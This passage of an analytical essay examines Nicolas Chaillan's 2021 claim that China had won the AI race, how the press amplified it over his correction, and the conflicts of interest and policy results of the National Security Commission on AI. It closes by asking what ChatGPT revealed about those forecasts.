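The *Financial Times* published its interview on Sunday, 10 October. Chaillan told the newspaper that the United States had "no competing fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years. He called the contest "already a done deal" and "already over in my opinion". He said that cyber defenses in some government departments were at "kindergarten level". He expected China to dominate with or without a war, and called the question of war "anecdotal", apparently meaning beside the point.

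The next day, The Washington Times (2021) quoted him as saying that his main message was "we have not lost the war but we need to wake up". Around the same time he posted the LinkedIn correction in which he denied ever saying that the United States had lost. He repeated the denial on television on 14 October.

| | Who is ahead now | What he expected later | Whether the United States could still win |
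|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 2 September | No clear statement | "No chance" for American children in 20 years | Yes, by being smarter and more efficient |
| *Financial Times*, 10 October | China, by implication | "No competing fighting chance" in 15 to 20 years | No, it was "a done deal" |
| The Washington Times, 11 October | The United States was falling behind | Doubt about his daughters' chances in 20 years | Yes, if it woke up |
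| LinkedIn correction | China, in AI and cyber | "No fighting chance" in 15 years | Yes, if it woke up "NOW" |

Most of Chaillan's statements are compatible. He was looking 15 to 20 years ahead each time, and his claim that China already led fits both the interview and the correction, because the US could be behind without having lost.

Chaillan contradicted himself in the last column. If the outcome is "a done deal", it can't depend on whether the United States wakes up. The word "lost" was in the *Financial Times* headline and not in the sentences the newspaper quoted from him, but "already over" is hard to read any other way. Overt Defense reported that he said he had been misquoted, but in the post it reproduced, he did not dispute the words "done deal".

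Chaillan may have stated a condition in the interview that the newspaper left out, or he may have exaggerated because he was angry. He had written in September that the United States could still win, and he said so again the day after the interview appeared, so his real view was probably the conditional one.

He backed down only on the outcome. In the same post he insisted that China was leading in AI and cyber "NOW", not in ten years "as some reports mention". He was dismissing the commission's ten-year forecast, and he added that 750-page government-funded reports always overstate how much time is left, "so no one is held accountable". His corrected position was still bolder than that of Schmidt, Work or anyone at the Pentagon, all of whom thought the United States was ahead or avoided saying it was behind.

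In his television interview, Chaillan said the matter was urgent because if a country falls behind in AI, "it is going to compound over time", so waiting five or ten years would be too late (Fox News, *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China in AI*, 2021). This could be true if better AI helps a country build the next generation of AI faster. But he had told The Washington Times that China was slowly catching up even in areas where the United States used to lead, which could not have happened if leads in technology always compounded.

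### Slow software at the Pentagon

Chaillan knew the Pentagon's software problems firsthand, and others confirmed them. The commission had already criticized the government for adopting AI slowly. At a Senate hearing in early October, Senator Mike Rounds cited Chaillan's departure as a sign of growing frustration over the lack of investment in joint command and control. In early 2022, many department employees read an open letter headed "fix our computers." ClearanceJobs' *Another Top DoD Official Says Goodbye to the Pentagon* (2022) linked both episodes to the exit that April of Preston Dunlap, chief architect of the Air Force and Space Force.

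Chaillan gave a rough measure of the problem, telling The Washington Times that SpaceX could update its software in a day, while the government would take one to five years. He didn't say which government systems he meant, and his own team had updated the software on a U-2 spy plane while it was flying. Still, auditors could check the claim by recording how long the Pentagon takes to update its systems.

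Evidence of American delays, however complete, would not show that China was ahead without comparable evidence about China. If a software update took the Pentagon three years and the People's Liberation Army five, the United States would be slow but still ahead. Chaillan did not estimate how fast Chinese forces delivered software, and the purchasing records that CSET's researchers studied don't show it either.

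Much of what he described was also not about AI. He told the *Financial Times* that he had spent his time "fixing basic cloud things and laptops". Bad laptops hold back military AI, because soldiers can't use a model if they can't connect to it, but they don't affect whether American companies can build one. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, told The Washington Times (2021) that the idea of the military leading this research was "sort of laughable", because so much American innovation came from private companies.

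Chaillan's experience does support the commission's narrower warning that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage by adopting AI too slowly. He had good evidence for the part of that forecast about the United States.

### Google, ethics and Chinese companies

Chaillan also blamed Google, which he said was reluctant to work with the Defense Department on AI. Esper had acknowledged two years earlier that American firms were free to refuse military contracts. The complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that China led in AI, because Google's refusal would matter only if Google had AI that the Pentagon needed. The reluctance did not last. Google supplied the first model for GenAI.mil, the AI service that the Pentagon launched for its staff in December 2025.

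He also complained that Americans spent too long debating the ethics of AI. In The Washington Times, he objected to Congress asking the Pentagon to "spend 50 to 60% of the AI funding we get on ethics". He didn't name a budget, and it is unclear whether "we" meant the Air Force or the whole department. If he meant the whole department, the usual estimates of its AI spending in 2020, $800 million to $1.3 billion, would put ethics spending at $400 million to $780 million a year. That is at least 20 times the sum he couldn't get for JADC2. Programs that large would be easy to find in a budget, but he didn't identify any.

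Chaillan may have been exaggerating for effect, or counting as ethics work what other people would call testing. An ethics policy might require an engineer to check whether a target-recognition system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, but a commander would want that check done anyway. To show that ethics had slowed the Pentagon down, Chaillan would have needed to name projects that ethics reviews had delayed, and he named none in his interviews with The Washington Times and Fox News.

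According to The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI* (2021), the *Financial Times* reported Chaillan's view that Chinese companies were making a "massive investment" in AI without regard to ethics. That view was too simple even then. Verdict noted that China had just released ethical guidelines for AI that emphasized privacy and users' autonomy. The guidelines are little evidence of how Chinese companies or the security services behaved in practice, but Chinese officials were evidently having a similar debate about ethics.

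Central to Chaillan's case was his claim that China could get data and AI faster than the Pentagon because it could tell Chinese companies what to do, or "mandate these companies to work with them", as he put it to Fox News. Other officials agreed that Beijing had this power, but it is much harder to check how much Beijing gained from using it. The 2020 purchasing records show that private firms won military contracts, but not whether anyone had compelled them to sell. Verdict also cited researchers in China and Colorado who thought that weak links between Chinese universities and companies might stifle innovation. If those links were weak, the government's power to give orders had not produced close cooperation everywhere.

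### What the public could not see

Chaillan's remaining basis for his claim was classified information, which nobody outside government can check. He complained to The Washington Times that technology workers who disliked the military but accepted their own companies' business in China "don't see the classified stuff we see".

Chaillan's access to classified information is a reason to take him seriously, because he may have known of Chinese systems that never appear in purchasing notices or research papers. But other officials, some much more senior, also had access, and none of them publicly drew his conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether he had seen something the others hadn't or judged the same material differently.

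Chaillan said he was willing to appear at congressional hearings but wanted part of his testimony unclassified so that the public could hear it.

### Iyer, Kirby and Kendall

Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, gave the most direct reply. "It's absolutely not true," he told a Breaking Defense reporter who asked about Chaillan's claim at an Army conference (*'Absolutely Not True'*). He argued that the Pentagon worked closely with industry and shared intelligence with its allies. He said the Chinese had nothing like that and were "operating in a vacuum", relying on cyberattacks to find out what the Americans had.

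Iyer offered no more evidence than Chaillan had. His description of China as isolated is also hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that about a quarter of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019 were American-Chinese collaborations. And if Chinese hackers were stealing American technology, that would help China catch up.

Iyer conceded that China was very good at using AI to control people, but said that otherwise the United States had "the best AI technology", counting what the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the government and their industrial partners had combined. Chaillan complained that the Pentagon could not get much of industry's technology or use it quickly. Both men could be right, because Iyer was describing what the country had, while Chaillan was describing how much of it reached the armed forces.

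Chaillan responded on LinkedIn by calling Iyer incompetent and demanding that he resign. The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* quoted his accusation that Iyer had built a separate Army cloud when the Air Force's shared system was "light years ahead". He also accused Iyer of "lying to our citizens" by pretending that Army systems came with AI built in. This was mostly a dispute between two American services about software, and the accusations provide no evidence about China.

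A reporter raised the interview with the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, at a briefing on 12 October. Kirby said that Chaillan was "entitled to his views" and that the department's leaders were focused on developing AI responsibly. The reporter read out the "done deal" quotation and asked, "Is he wrong?" Kirby answered that he was "not going to qualify or characterize his views", according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby Press Conference Transcript October 12* (2021).

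Kirby neither denied nor admitted that the fight was over, saying only that there was a lot of work to do and that the department was committed to doing it. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China* made his response sound firmer, reporting that the Pentagon "insists the fight is not over".

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall invited Chaillan in to talk, though the timing suggests this did not mean Kendall accepted the warning about China. Chaillan told The Washington Times that Kendall had contacted him "right after the announcement of my exit", weeks before the interview. The Air Force's account of the meeting mentions Chaillan's recommendations on software development but not China. Chaillan said he had agreed to serve as an unpaid consultant, while the Air Force said only that the two men had left open the possibility of further discussions.

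### Critics and supporters in the press

The Next Web accused Chaillan of spreading propaganda and denied that China was ahead by any measure. Its main evidence was that Google was worth over a trillion dollars, about 18 times as much as Baidu, one of China's top AI companies. That gap shows how much richer the largest American companies were, but investors valued Google mostly for its advertising business. The Next Web was also wrong that no measure favored China. By 2021 China published more AI papers than the United States, and Schmidt, who thought the United States was ahead, considered the Chinese well ahead in face recognition.

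Michael Orme, a China specialist at the research firm GlobalData, agreed with Chaillan. "The guy's right," he told Verdict. He credited China's rise to its surveillance data, its government's control over companies and the shock its leaders felt in 2016, when Google's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at Go. He expected projects such as Wu Dao 2.0, a large AI model from a Beijing institute, to secure China's position. Duncan Jones, who worked on cybersecurity at the company Cambridge Quantum, told Verdict that China had "by no means won", partly because he expected quantum computers to change what AI could do. Neither man compared the two countries' AI systems.

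Waldo wrote, "We haven't lost yet, but we could if we don't invest in the future." The Washington Times presented him as less pessimistic than Chaillan, and he probably was about the state of the contest in 2021. But his statement is very close to Chaillan's own correction. So after Chaillan withdrew his claim that the contest was "already over", the two men differed mainly about how much danger the United States was in.

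### How the first quotation outran the correction

Other news organizations repeated the interview within hours, and some made it blunter. Chaillan's quoted words were "done deal" and "already over". Faulconbridge opened the Reuters story by saying, in summary rather than quotation, that China "has won the artificial intelligence battle". CGTN's *U.S. has already lost AI fight to China, FT reports* (2021) then attributed almost the same sentence to Chaillan. CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, and an American official's admission of defeat was welcome news for it.

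Tech Wire Asia (2021) wrongly treated Chaillan's opinion as if it had superseded the Center for Data Innovation's scores. It noted that the center had found a substantial American lead in January, then wrote "That was then" and turned to Chaillan's interview. But nobody had measured anything new, and Chaillan had only given a newspaper his opinion a week after leaving his job.

Some of the early stories may have gone out before he posted his correction, but that is a weaker excuse for later ones. *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible* (2021), a Council on Foreign Relations blog post published on 28 October, began with the original quotation, although Chaillan had been saying for more than two weeks that American leadership was still possible.

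Most outlets that reported the correction gave it little prominence. Breaking Defense put it in parentheses. The War Zone added it to the end of a long article on 14 October, under a headline that still described the Pentagon as "already losing" the race. The Next Web quoted it at length but treated it as an attempt to get out of what he had said. Overt Defense, unusually, put the correction in its headline.

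The original claim unsurprisingly reached more people than the correction. "It is already over" fits in a headline and is news when a former Pentagon official says it. "We will lose in 15 years if we don't wake up" was hardly news, because it was close to what the commission had been saying since 2019. The new part of the correction, that China already led in AI, got little attention, perhaps because readers who had seen the first quotation took it for granted.

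### Ask Sage

Verdict reported that, at the time of the interview, Chaillan's LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and technology chief of Prevent Breach, which sold cybersecurity to federal agencies and businesses. In 2023 he founded Ask Sage, which sells generative AI to government.

Ask Sage gave officials access to several companies' large language models through one secure system, including for classified work, and did not compete with the companies that train such models. Its business was AI adoption, which Chaillan had accused the Pentagon of neglecting. Koppelman and Spendley, in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, listed an Army contract worth up to $49 million over five years and a $10 million award from the Pentagon's AI office in June 2025. Their publisher's investment fund was betting against BigBear.ai's shares at the time, which is a reason for caution about their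 judgments.

BigBear.ai, a defense contractor in Virginia, agreed in November 2025 to buy Ask Sage for $250 million. Its chief executive said that Ask Sage had 100,000 users in 27 agencies, as Washington Technology's *BigBear pushes into agentic AI arena with $250M acquisition* reported. Koppelman and Spendley put the price at ten times Ask Sage's annual recurring revenue, which implies revenue of about $25 million. BigBear.ai paid in cash and completed the purchase on 31 December, according to its announcement, *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*.

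Chaillan became BigBear.ai's chief technology officer and continued to criticize the Pentagon. He called its launch of GenAI.mil, a competitor to Ask Sage, "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic". He also accused the Air Force of retaliating against him for his 2021 resignation. In March 2026 he stepped down to focus on his family but stayed on as an adviser, according to GovConWire's *Kevin McAleenan Highlights BigBear.ai's Strong Financial Position in 2025 Financial Report*.

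## The interests behind the warnings and the policies they asked for

Chaillan began selling AI to the government after he gave his warning. Several commissioners already had a financial interest in government spending on AI when they gave theirs, and in their final report they asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars.

### What Congress asked for

In 2018 Congress told the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. The commissioners had to send findings and recommendations to Congress and the president, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Northrop pointed out in *The Bridge Builder* (2022), a profile of Schmidt, that China was not supposed to be the commission's only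 subject. Congress's list of nine topics also included ethics.

A body with these instructions needs a list of actions and a reason for Congress to take them. It has much less need to measure carefully how far ahead or behind the country is. This probably explains why the final report itemizes funding requests as small as $1 million for the State Department to track public opinion, according to The Washington Times, but supports its central forecast about China with only a few thin sources.

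The staff also drafted legislation for Congress. Schmidt told an audience in September 2021 that the staff had the idea of writing "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass", according to an October 2022 CNBC investigation that Newsio republished.

### The fifteen members

The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees each chose one commissioner, and the Trump administration chose the other three. When Trump signed the law, he welcomed the commission but objected on constitutional grounds to members of Congress choosing 12 of the 15 members of an executive branch body, according to the White House (2018).

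| Member | Position | Who made the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Founder, Schmidt Futures | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | AI group supervisor, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
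| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
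| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners | Wilbur Ross, secretary of commerce |
| William Mark | Division director, SRI International | James Mattis, secretary of defense |
| Jason Matheny | Director, CSET | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
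| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | James Mattis, secretary of defense |

Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore worked for four companies that sell cloud computing, and all four companies wanted the Pentagon as a customer. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among them. The contract gives an idea of how much business was at stake, though it did not result from the commission's report.

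Horvitz and Moore abstained from chapters 2 and 11 of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. Chapter 2 covered the foundations of future defense. Chapter 11 contained the request for research money, along with a plan for a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing. VentureBeat reported no other abstentions, although Amazon and Oracle also sold cloud computing.

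When a reporter asked about bias, Horvitz said the commission had involved civil society groups and academics in its work, according to Defense One. The commission also approved the report unanimously, according to its announcement in Datanami (2021). Since both parties had chosen the members, the unanimous vote is good evidence that the recommendations were not partisan. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because nearly every member had built a career in technology or defense and could be expected to favor more spending on both.

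### Closed meetings and a lawsuit

In its first year the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns on privacy, asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. After getting neither, it filed a lawsuit in September 2019 with claims under several laws.

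Judge Trevor McFadden first refused to order the quick release of records, because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm. He then ruled for EPIC twice. On 3 December 2019 he held that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone could request its existing records. EPIC (2019) reported that he compared the government's asking him not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child".

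The government then used this defeat to argue that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee. Only advisory committees had to announce their meetings and let the public in. On 1 June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both. He dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law because the commission had no power to make binding decisions. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

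The commissioners therefore wrote their 2019 interim report in private, while the public could watch part of the work on the final one. The records EPIC obtained also show a little of how opinions of China reached the commission. In August 2019 Schmidt sent his executive director comments on a draft statement of the commission's beliefs. They began with an unnamed friend's remark that Western societies were increasingly reluctant to deploy advanced computing, while people in China seemed to support it, according to emails EPIC (2021) published. An executive may reasonably pass on what he hears from friends, but people outside the commission could not assess this kind of evidence.

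### Schmidt's investments

Five months after his appointment, Schmidt invested in Beacon, a startup that used AI to manage freight. CNBC found that he and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. He made some of these himself. Venture capital firms that he and his family foundation had partly financed made many more, so he had a stake in those companies but may not have picked them.

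CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken the law or any ethics rule. People close to him said he had disclosed the investments in a confidential government filing, and his spokesperson said he had followed all the rules. But the public could not see the filing, and his biography on the commission's website did not mention the investments. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called the arrangement "absolutely a conflict of interest", though technically legal. He said Schmidt could have published his holdings or stopped investing in AI until the commission finished.

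Disclosure to an ethics officer can stop an official from breaking the rules, but it doesn't help a senator or a newspaper reader decide how much to trust a warning.

In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin how the Pentagon had handled Eric Schmidt's possible conflicts of interest. She wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest*, 2022). That total includes other people's money, so it overstates Schmidt's own stake.

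Schmidt also had money in China. In 2019 his family's foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that channeled money to Hillhouse Capital, a private equity firm that had invested in many Chinese AI companies, according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (April 2024) by the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group. In 2021 the commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" in a passage about the competition the West faced. Bloomberg News reported in 2023 that another Schmidt foundation held shares in Alibaba and Tencent.

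The group also obtained emails about Schmidt's trip to Beijing in November 2019. An employee of Schmidt Futures asked the commission's staff whom Schmidt might meet about AI "in a personal capacity", and a research director at the commission was "happy to help out". Federal rules generally bar officials like Schmidt from using government staff for personal business. The emails don't show whom the staff suggested. On the trip, Schmidt had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who had compared China's data to Saudi oil. According to a summary from Tsinghua University, he also told a former Chinese deputy foreign minister that America should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

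The Tech Transparency Project contrasted Schmidt's public warnings with his private dealings. But his Chinese holdings are evidence against a financial motive for the warnings, because they stood to lose value if an alarmed Congress restricted Chinese companies. His American investments did stand to gain if Congress spent more on AI. The Hillhouse stake was also less than a thousandth of his fortune, which CNBC put at about $20 billion.

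Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, told CNBC that a technology billionaire in charge of such a commission would always conclude that the answer was "give my investments more money". That may describe how wealthy people reason, but it isn't evidence about whether China was catching up. Schmidt's forecast about highly cited papers held up fairly well, even though he had a financial interest.

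The interest matters more for the commission's claims that readers can't check for themselves. To accept that China was moving "with more determination", a reader has to rely on the judgment of people who would benefit if Congress believed them. It makes no difference who pointed out where the world's advanced chips come from, because anyone can check that.

Critics of the warnings also have backers. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used fear of China to win contracts and avoid regulation. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET, whose researchers helped shape the American policy the article describes.

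### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, and the United States rushed to build more of its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate then found that the Soviets had four, against about forty American ones. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) compared this mistake with "some of the frothier warnings" in Washington about an AI gap with China.

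The comparison is strongest on secrecy. Officials in the 1950s kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years and sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy. Chaillan likewise appealed to classified material. AI may be even harder to judge than missiles, because progress in software is fairly easy to fake. The Bulletin cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argued that a convincing pretense could push rivals into expensive attempts to match something that didn't exist.

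The comparison with the missile gap fits less well with what the officials said. Believers in the missile gap thought the Soviet Union was already ahead, while Schmidt, Work and the commission thought the United States was ahead but might lose its lead. A count of missiles could disprove the earlier claim, but no data from 2021 could do the same for a forecast about 2030. China was also gaining on public measures such as its share of the most-cited papers, whereas the Soviet lead in missiles had never existed. Chaillan's warning is the one most like the missile gap claim.

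To justify a new research agency, the commissioners recalled that Congress had greatly increased science funding after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Sputnik helped create the fear of a missile gap, but the science funding proved useful anyway, so exaggerated alarm can still lead to good policy.

Other scholars object to the idea of an AI arms race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to agree that the term doesn't fit the competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military uses. Declarations of an arms race are usually political rhetoric, often used to press for more spending, according to *AI and arms races*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank.

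### What the commission wanted

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the chapter with the largest spending request, begins by stating that the United States "remains the world's artificial intelligence (AI) leader". The commissioners argued that this lead had underlying weaknesses, with professors and graduate students leaving universities for industry and too few new specialists to replace them.

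They asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. They started from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020, and doubling that every year gives $32 billion in 2025, a year early. The figures match if the first doubling, to $2 billion, comes in fiscal 2022, the first budget that Congress had not yet passed.

A new National Technology Foundation would handle much of the money, turning scientific results into working technology and spending about $20 billion a year by 2026. The commissioners also wanted 30 more AI research institutes, for $600 million in total, and five-year awards of about $5.5 million each for up to 100 top researchers at a time. They called their first $40 billion a "modest down payment" and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years.

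They recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research, about five times what it was spending. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that troops would have basic digital skills and the networks and software to use AI in training, exercises and operations.

The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. They called for subsidies for chip factories in the United States, to reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan, and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated the equipment market, so their three governments could make it very hard for China to catch up if they acted together.

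The companies with seats on the commission had little to lose from these proposals. They bought chips in huge numbers and would benefit from a more secure supply. Export controls mostly hurt companies that sell chips or chipmaking machines to China, and none of those companies had a seat.

### Research money

Congress adopted many of the commission's ideas, but spending on civilian AI research fell far short of its target. According to Stanford's AI Index, civilian agencies spent about $1.7 billion on AI research in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023. The commission had called for $2 billion and $4 billion in those years. To reach its goal of $32 billion, spending would have had to grow almost 18-fold in the next three years.

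The funding request was never likely to be met. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in every field, has a total budget of about $9 billion a year. Peterson (2021), writing for the American Institute of Physics the week the report came out, noted that the request went well beyond the levels Congress had set two months earlier in the National AI Initiative Act.

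The shortfall hurt American invention less than the commissioners feared. They wanted federal money to go to important work that companies might neglect, such as learning without human supervision and "more general AI", but companies went on to spend enormous sums on both. That spending did less for universities, whose losses to industry had been one of the commission's main reasons for asking for federal money.

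### Defense bills and the chip subsidies

The defense bill that Congress passed at the start of 2021 already included several of the commission's early recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. CNBC found that Congress later enacted sections of the commission's draft text word for word. Few advisory bodies achieve this, though the sums were often small. CNBC's example was $75 million in the fiscal 2023 defense bill "for implementing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommendations". Warren's office traced the money to the Senate's version of the bill. The $75 million is less than 1 percent of the $8 billion a year that the commission wanted for defense research.

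Schmidt claimed much more in September 2021, when he said that one bill in Congress had been "modified by $200 billion dollars", thanks essentially to the commission's staff. CNBC did not name the bill, but the size fits the one that became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022.

The act provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to subsidize factories. It also set up a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation, a much smaller version of the independent agency that the commissioners had proposed. Congress authorized $20 billion for the directorate over five years, while the commissioners had wanted $20 billion every year. Even the smaller amount was not guaranteed, because Congress still had to appropriate the money.

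Schmidt and his associates "played a major role" in shaping the CHIPS Act, which could benefit his network of investments, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*. But the act also had other supporters. Chipmakers wanted the subsidies, carmakers had closed production lines for lack of chips during the pandemic, and Congress had approved the subsidy program in principle before the commission finished its report. The commission probably made the act easier to pass, but some chip subsidies would very likely have passed without it.

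The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he funded with his own money to continue the commission's work. It had the same executive director and more than a dozen of the same staff. Its board of advisers included Work and Thornberry, the congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission.

### The export controls of October 2022

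On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. This went further than the commission's main request, which was about the equipment. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own equipment rules in 2023, creating roughly the three-country arrangement the commissioners had proposed.

The commission influenced the controls partly through its people. According to Transformer, *WIRED* traced the key work on the controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, the former commissioner. He doubted that China's data gave it a great advantage, so he had good reason to concentrate on chips, where the United States had a real lead and the means to protect it.

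The controls cost American companies sales, and Nvidia called them "misguided". Officials issued them almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the controls were not a response to it.

### The Pentagon after 2021

According to Transformer, the Pentagon more than doubled its budget request for AI in three years, from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. The 2024 request was still less than a quarter of the $8 billion that the commission recommended.

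A more recent estimate looks much higher. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at CNAS, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounted for roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. That would be about $8.5 billion of a budget of around $850 billion, slightly above the commission's target. The two figures may differ because spending rose after 2024, or because Scharre counted drones and other autonomous systems that the budget request left out. Scharre argued that 1 percent was too little to count as an arms race. He thought the United States and China were competing over who could adopt AI better.

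In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Chaillan had complained about missing funding and basic IT shortly before the merger, which could not by itself fix old networks.

GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, the last month of the commission's target year. It gives the department's roughly three million staff access to commercial language models for unclassified work, such as summarizing documents and drafting text. In February 2026, OpenAI announced it was adding a version of ChatGPT alongside Google's model.

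GenAI.mil meets part of the commission's definition of "AI-ready" because it gives almost everyone in the department access to modern software. But the commissioners also wanted troops to use AI in exercises and operations. A unit whose officers draft memos with GenAI.mil may still have radar and drones that can't share their data.

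## What ChatGPT showed about the evidence

GenAI.mil runs on large language models, a kind of AI that officials hardly mentioned in their warnings of 2019 to 2021. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was the most visible advance in AI for years, and it was an advance in invention, where Schmidt had expected the United States to lose its lead. Chinese companies took more than three months to show the public anything similar.

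ChatGPT weakened the evidence for the warnings more than the warnings themselves. Apart from Chaillan, the officials had warned mainly about later years, so an American success in 2022 could not prove them wrong. But it was strong evidence against Chaillan's corrected claim that China was already leading. Most of the officials had judged China's speed by its research papers, data, networks and government plans. ChatGPT cast doubt on that method, because China was doing extremely well by those measures just before it turned out to be behind.

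### How Chinese companies responded

Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, wrote from Hong Kong in January 2023 that conference speakers there were already wondering how ChatGPT would affect China's technology companies, although OpenAI did not offer it in Hong Kong or mainland China. He also cited a study by Nikkei Asia and the publisher Elsevier, which found that China had produced twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2021 and had 70 percent more papers in the most-cited tenth. ChatGPT came from OpenAI, even though Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei were among the ten companies publishing the most important AI research.

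In March 2023, Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. Gordon (2023) reported in *ChatGPT’s rise has China scrambling to catch up* that Baidu was still testing Ernie Bot in August, and thought that ChatGPT's success had surprised the Chinese technology giants. Users had posted unflattering comparisons. When asked for the best age for a woman to marry, ChatGPT replied that it depended on her circumstances, while Ernie Bot recommended 20 to 25 and warned that her value would then fall daily. Baidu said that it had since improved the model enough to beat OpenAI's in Chinese. The anecdote and Baidu's claim are poor measures of the models' quality, but Baidu's delay is clear.

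Schmidt's own organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that China was behind. Its *Generative AI* (September 2023) judged that China's efforts in generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, "lag behind U.S. platforms". It did not estimate the gap in months or years, and it also counted China among the very few countries able to build the most advanced language models.

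### GPT-3 in the commission's report

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a paper OpenAI released in May 2020, about nine months before the commission finished its work, described an earlier model called GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its most important ability was the few-shot learning in the title. A user could type a few examples of a task, and GPT-3 would often do it with no further training. The same model could summarize an email, answer trivia questions and write a simple program. This weakened the case for China's strength, much of which depended on the assumption that engineers had to train a separate model for each problem.

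The commissioners cited the paper. NSCAI's January 2021 draft has a table of six current uses of AI, which lists language alongside uses such as preventive vehicle maintenance and livestock monitoring. The language entry describes systems that could answer questions and generate code from verbal descriptions. Elsewhere in the draft, the commissioners anticipated systems that could summarize complicated material and hold "human-like conversation", which roughly describes ChatGPT, released almost two years later.

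NSCAI did not foresee how much training far larger models on far more text would matter. In its final report, it expected the next decade of research to concentrate on building existing knowledge into AI, finding new ways of learning, and making systems more robust and trustworthy. It did not list such training, although companies were about to spend billions of dollars on it. In the draft, the commissioners had called breakthroughs in more general AI "decades away and in no way guaranteed".

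The warnings also failed to address which country was ahead in language models. NSCAI's summary of its China chapter lists natural language processing first among the fields where Chinese firms had made "pathfinding advances", but does not compare those advances with GPT-3.

In the commissioners' defense, specialists did not foresee generative AI either. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing wrote in *Science in the Context of AI* that it "took even the computer science community by surprise". The commission's members included the head of research at Microsoft and the head of cloud AI at Google, so it is hard to see whom else Congress should have asked. But a forecast about the next decade has to allow for surprises, and the commission's forecast mostly extended the trends of the previous decade.

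### Wu Dao 2.0

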